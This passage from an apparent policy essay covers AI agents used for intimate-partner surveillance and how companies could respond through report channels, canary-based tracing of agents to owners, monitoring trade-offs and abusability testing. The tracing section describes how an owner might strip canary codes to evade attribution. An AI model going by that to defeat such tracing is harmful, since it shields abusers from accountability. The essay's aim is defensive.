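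Before cutting off access, a disconnect button could show the user what the other person is likely to notice and when. It could also offer to save a copy of the log, so that she doesn't destroy evidence, and let her choose a time to disconnect, such as after she has reached a friend's house. These steps should be optional, because some people need to cut off access immediately.

Regular expiry might also give a woman an innocent explanation for why an agent lost access to her account. If an email service disconnected every agent after 30 days unless the account's owner renewed the connection, a woman who let it lapse could truthfully say that this happens to everyone. Expiry wouldn't help if the abuser knew her password or could order her to reconnect the agent. The idea follows from Levy and Schneier's warning about cutting off access without an explanation, but researchers would need to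 test it with survivors before a company relied on it.

### Closing accounts and listening to targets

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they may end a user's access for breaking their rules. This resembles the bans on stalkerware sellers, but banning a seller can cut off all of its customers, while closing an account affects only one user, who can open another or switch to a different company. Anthropic forbids using a second account to get around a ban, but the record on seller bans suggests that such a rule needs active enforcement.

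Companies often can't tell that a conversation is part of a campaign of abuse. The target may know, but she may not be a customer and usually can't see the conversation. Anthropic offers an email address and a button inside its products for reporting harmful outputs. The button is of little use to a woman who has only received the results. OpenAI says it provides a simple way to report misuse, but the allegations in Doe's lawsuit suggest that being able to send a report is not enough. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes the central complaint as a failure to restrict the man's access despite repeated warnings.

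A useful channel would accept reports from people without an account and from a clinic or support worker acting for them. The target should be able to send what she has, such as messages, dates and the name of the person she suspects. Someone with authority to act should reply by a fixed deadline and preserve the relevant records.

The company should also ask her what might happen if it closes the account. A man who loses access the day after his ex-wife has threatened to report him will guess that she reported him. She may want time to talk to an advocate or move somewhere safer first. But if she is in immediate danger, the company may have to act without waiting for her answer.

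Abusers could also misuse the channel. A man who has already told his new girlfriend that his ex-wife is a stalker could tell an AI company the same thing, and the company could close an account that his ex-wife uses for work. Staff therefore need to look for evidence in the account before they close it, and the user needs a way to appeal, which OpenAI already offers.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

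Even if the target reports harassment, the company may not be able to find the account behind it, because it doesn't know which of its users' recorded sessions produced the messages. The target can see the messages but not who controls the agent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to match the messages to the session that produced them.

Tracing an agent to its user's account begins when the target reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, into something the agent will read. For example, it might reply to a harassing message with a made-up reference code. It then asks AI companies to search their records for the canary within a short period. A company that finds it can identify the account, warn or suspend the user, and keep the evidence.

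A careful owner could run a program that removes unusual codes before they reach the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which hide the signal in the meaning of the text. The reply might combine an unusual topic with a particular tone, and an agent couldn't answer sensibly if the program removed both. They report that simple codes gave almost perfect detection when the owner wasn't trying to evade it, and that semantic canaries withstood attempts at evasion.

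The method suits cases of partner abuse in some ways. If a survivor suspects that her ex-husband is behind a fake profile, a match with his account would be much better evidence than her suspicion. The company also keeps the search secret from the agent's owner, which gives the survivor time to plan.

But somebody has to communicate with the agent, and a reply might encourage the abuser to continue. The method is also harder to use against an agent that only reads. A support worker could send a coded message to an inbox that the survivor thinks an agent is monitoring. But nobody outside would see when the agent read it, so the company would have to search a longer period. If the agent checks only the survivor's location, there may be no text to hide a code in.

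Any system that reveals who owns an agent could also expose someone who is hiding. An abuser might try to identify a woman who runs an agent under a pseudonym by claiming that the agent was harassing him. Chocron and colleagues would limit searches to authorised bodies and keep records for audit, but her protection would still depend largely on how carefully those bodies check complaints.

### The privacy objection

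A company has to monitor what people ask its models if it wants to find abusers without waiting for a report. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse users' content and behaviour, and says that what they flag is then assessed. Google also combines automated systems with human review, according to a help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

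Many users object to having their conversations monitored. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger after OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might refer threats against other people to the police. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a stranger, and they may stop if they think an employee will read what they write.

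A survivor who types out her husband's death threats to ask for advice could trigger the same filter as a man writing threats. If the company misreads the conversation and sends the police to her home, her husband may learn that she sought help. The earlier example suggests that such mistakes could greatly outnumber the abusers a filter catches.

Monitoring less would limit the intrusion better than having people read only the small share of conversations that a computer flags, because 50,850 flags would still expose many innocent people. A company could check standing tasks that collect information about another person and leave ordinary conversations alone. It could also open an account's history only after a credible report from a target.

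A drawback of these limits is that nobody would report abusers whose targets don't know about the surveillance. Still, checking tasks and following up reports seems preferable to reading everyone's conversations. Companies could publish how many accounts they review, how many prove to be abusive and how many they restore on appeal. Those figures would replace the invented numbers in the example.

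### Models on the abuser's own computer

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If an abuser runs one on his own computer, its developer can't see his requests, close an account, search the records for a canary or make him install a safer version. Chocron and colleagues therefore exclude agents run this way from their method.

Safeguards can still apply to a man who uses an open-weight model if he runs it through a hosting company, as many people do. The hosting company has customer accounts and can keep records. Chocron and colleagues' method covers these services as well as companies like OpenAI.

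Someone could package an open-weight model as an agent for watching a partner and sell it to people who couldn't build one themselves. The nearest precedent is sideloaded stalkerware, whose vendors offered instructions and customer support, so buyers needed little skill. Regulators could pursue the seller of such an agent, as the FTC did with SpyFone, even if they couldn't control the model.

Other companies can still act when the AI provider can't. An agent on a private computer has to get its information from somewhere, so an email service can show the login and a location service can report unusual location checks. This is a strong reason to build notices and logs into the services that hold people's data as well as into agents.

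### Testing for abuse before release

In abusability testing, testers assume that a product works as designed and look for ways one person could use it to harm another, whereas security testers usually look for ways to break into it. Zhang and colleagues tested automation apps for abusability, and Freed and colleagues had earlier urged companies to review new features from an abuser's point of view.

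Testing agents for this kind of misuse needn't be expensive. Turk and Hutchings' participants needed only two hours to find many ways to misuse smart-home devices. Two testers could play a couple with linked accounts. The one playing the abuser would know his partner's password and have her unlocked phone for ten minutes. The company would then measure what the agent could collect, how long she took to discover the monitoring, and whether he could tell that she had removed it.

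The test should also include requests from possible victims, as Tan and colleagues' benchmark does. It should vary the requester's relationship to the person being asked about, because Lyu and colleagues found a gap between requests about partners and requests about strangers.

Employees who play these parts will miss things that survivors know, such as that getting a separate phone plan could start an argument. Clinics see how abuse works across many cases, and the research on automation recipes grew out of one clinic's work.

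Survivors should be free to decline or stop testing, and companies should pay those who take part. Companies should also pay clinics, because each client already takes a lot of volunteer time. Clinics need explicit permission from companies to test their agents. OpenAI's usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids people to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. Without permission, a clinic that typed in an abuser's requests to see what an agent would do could lose its account.

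Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that a company will fix it, as Apple's response to Zhang and colleagues showed. Abusability testing is therefore most likely to matter if the testers report to someone who can delay the release.

### What the law requires

Stalking laws apply to an abuser whatever tool he uses, but the duties of the company that supplies his agent are much less clear. The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law on the subject. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily "high-risk". Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as some used in courts or education. A personal assistant that sorts email may well not be high-risk. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

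Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act pays relatively little attention to deliberate misuse. A voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models goes much further, with extensive measures to prevent misuse. But the Act's extra duties for the most powerful models concern "systemic" risks. That term suggests large-scale harm, so it is doubtful whether one man's surveillance of his wife would count. He also has no duties as a "deployer" under the Act, because that term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

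American regulators have acted against companies that sold apps for secret monitoring. Those cases are a poor guide to what the provider of a general-purpose agent owes a target, because such an agent has many legitimate uses. Doe's lawsuit may help settle whether a company must act on warnings it receives, but the court has not yet decided this.

Lawmakers could model a law on the US Safe Connections Act, which sets a deadline for phone companies. The new law could require AI companies to answer a target's report within a set time, accept a signed statement from a support worker and preserve the account's records. It should improve on the Act by letting the target decide when the abuser finds out about the report.
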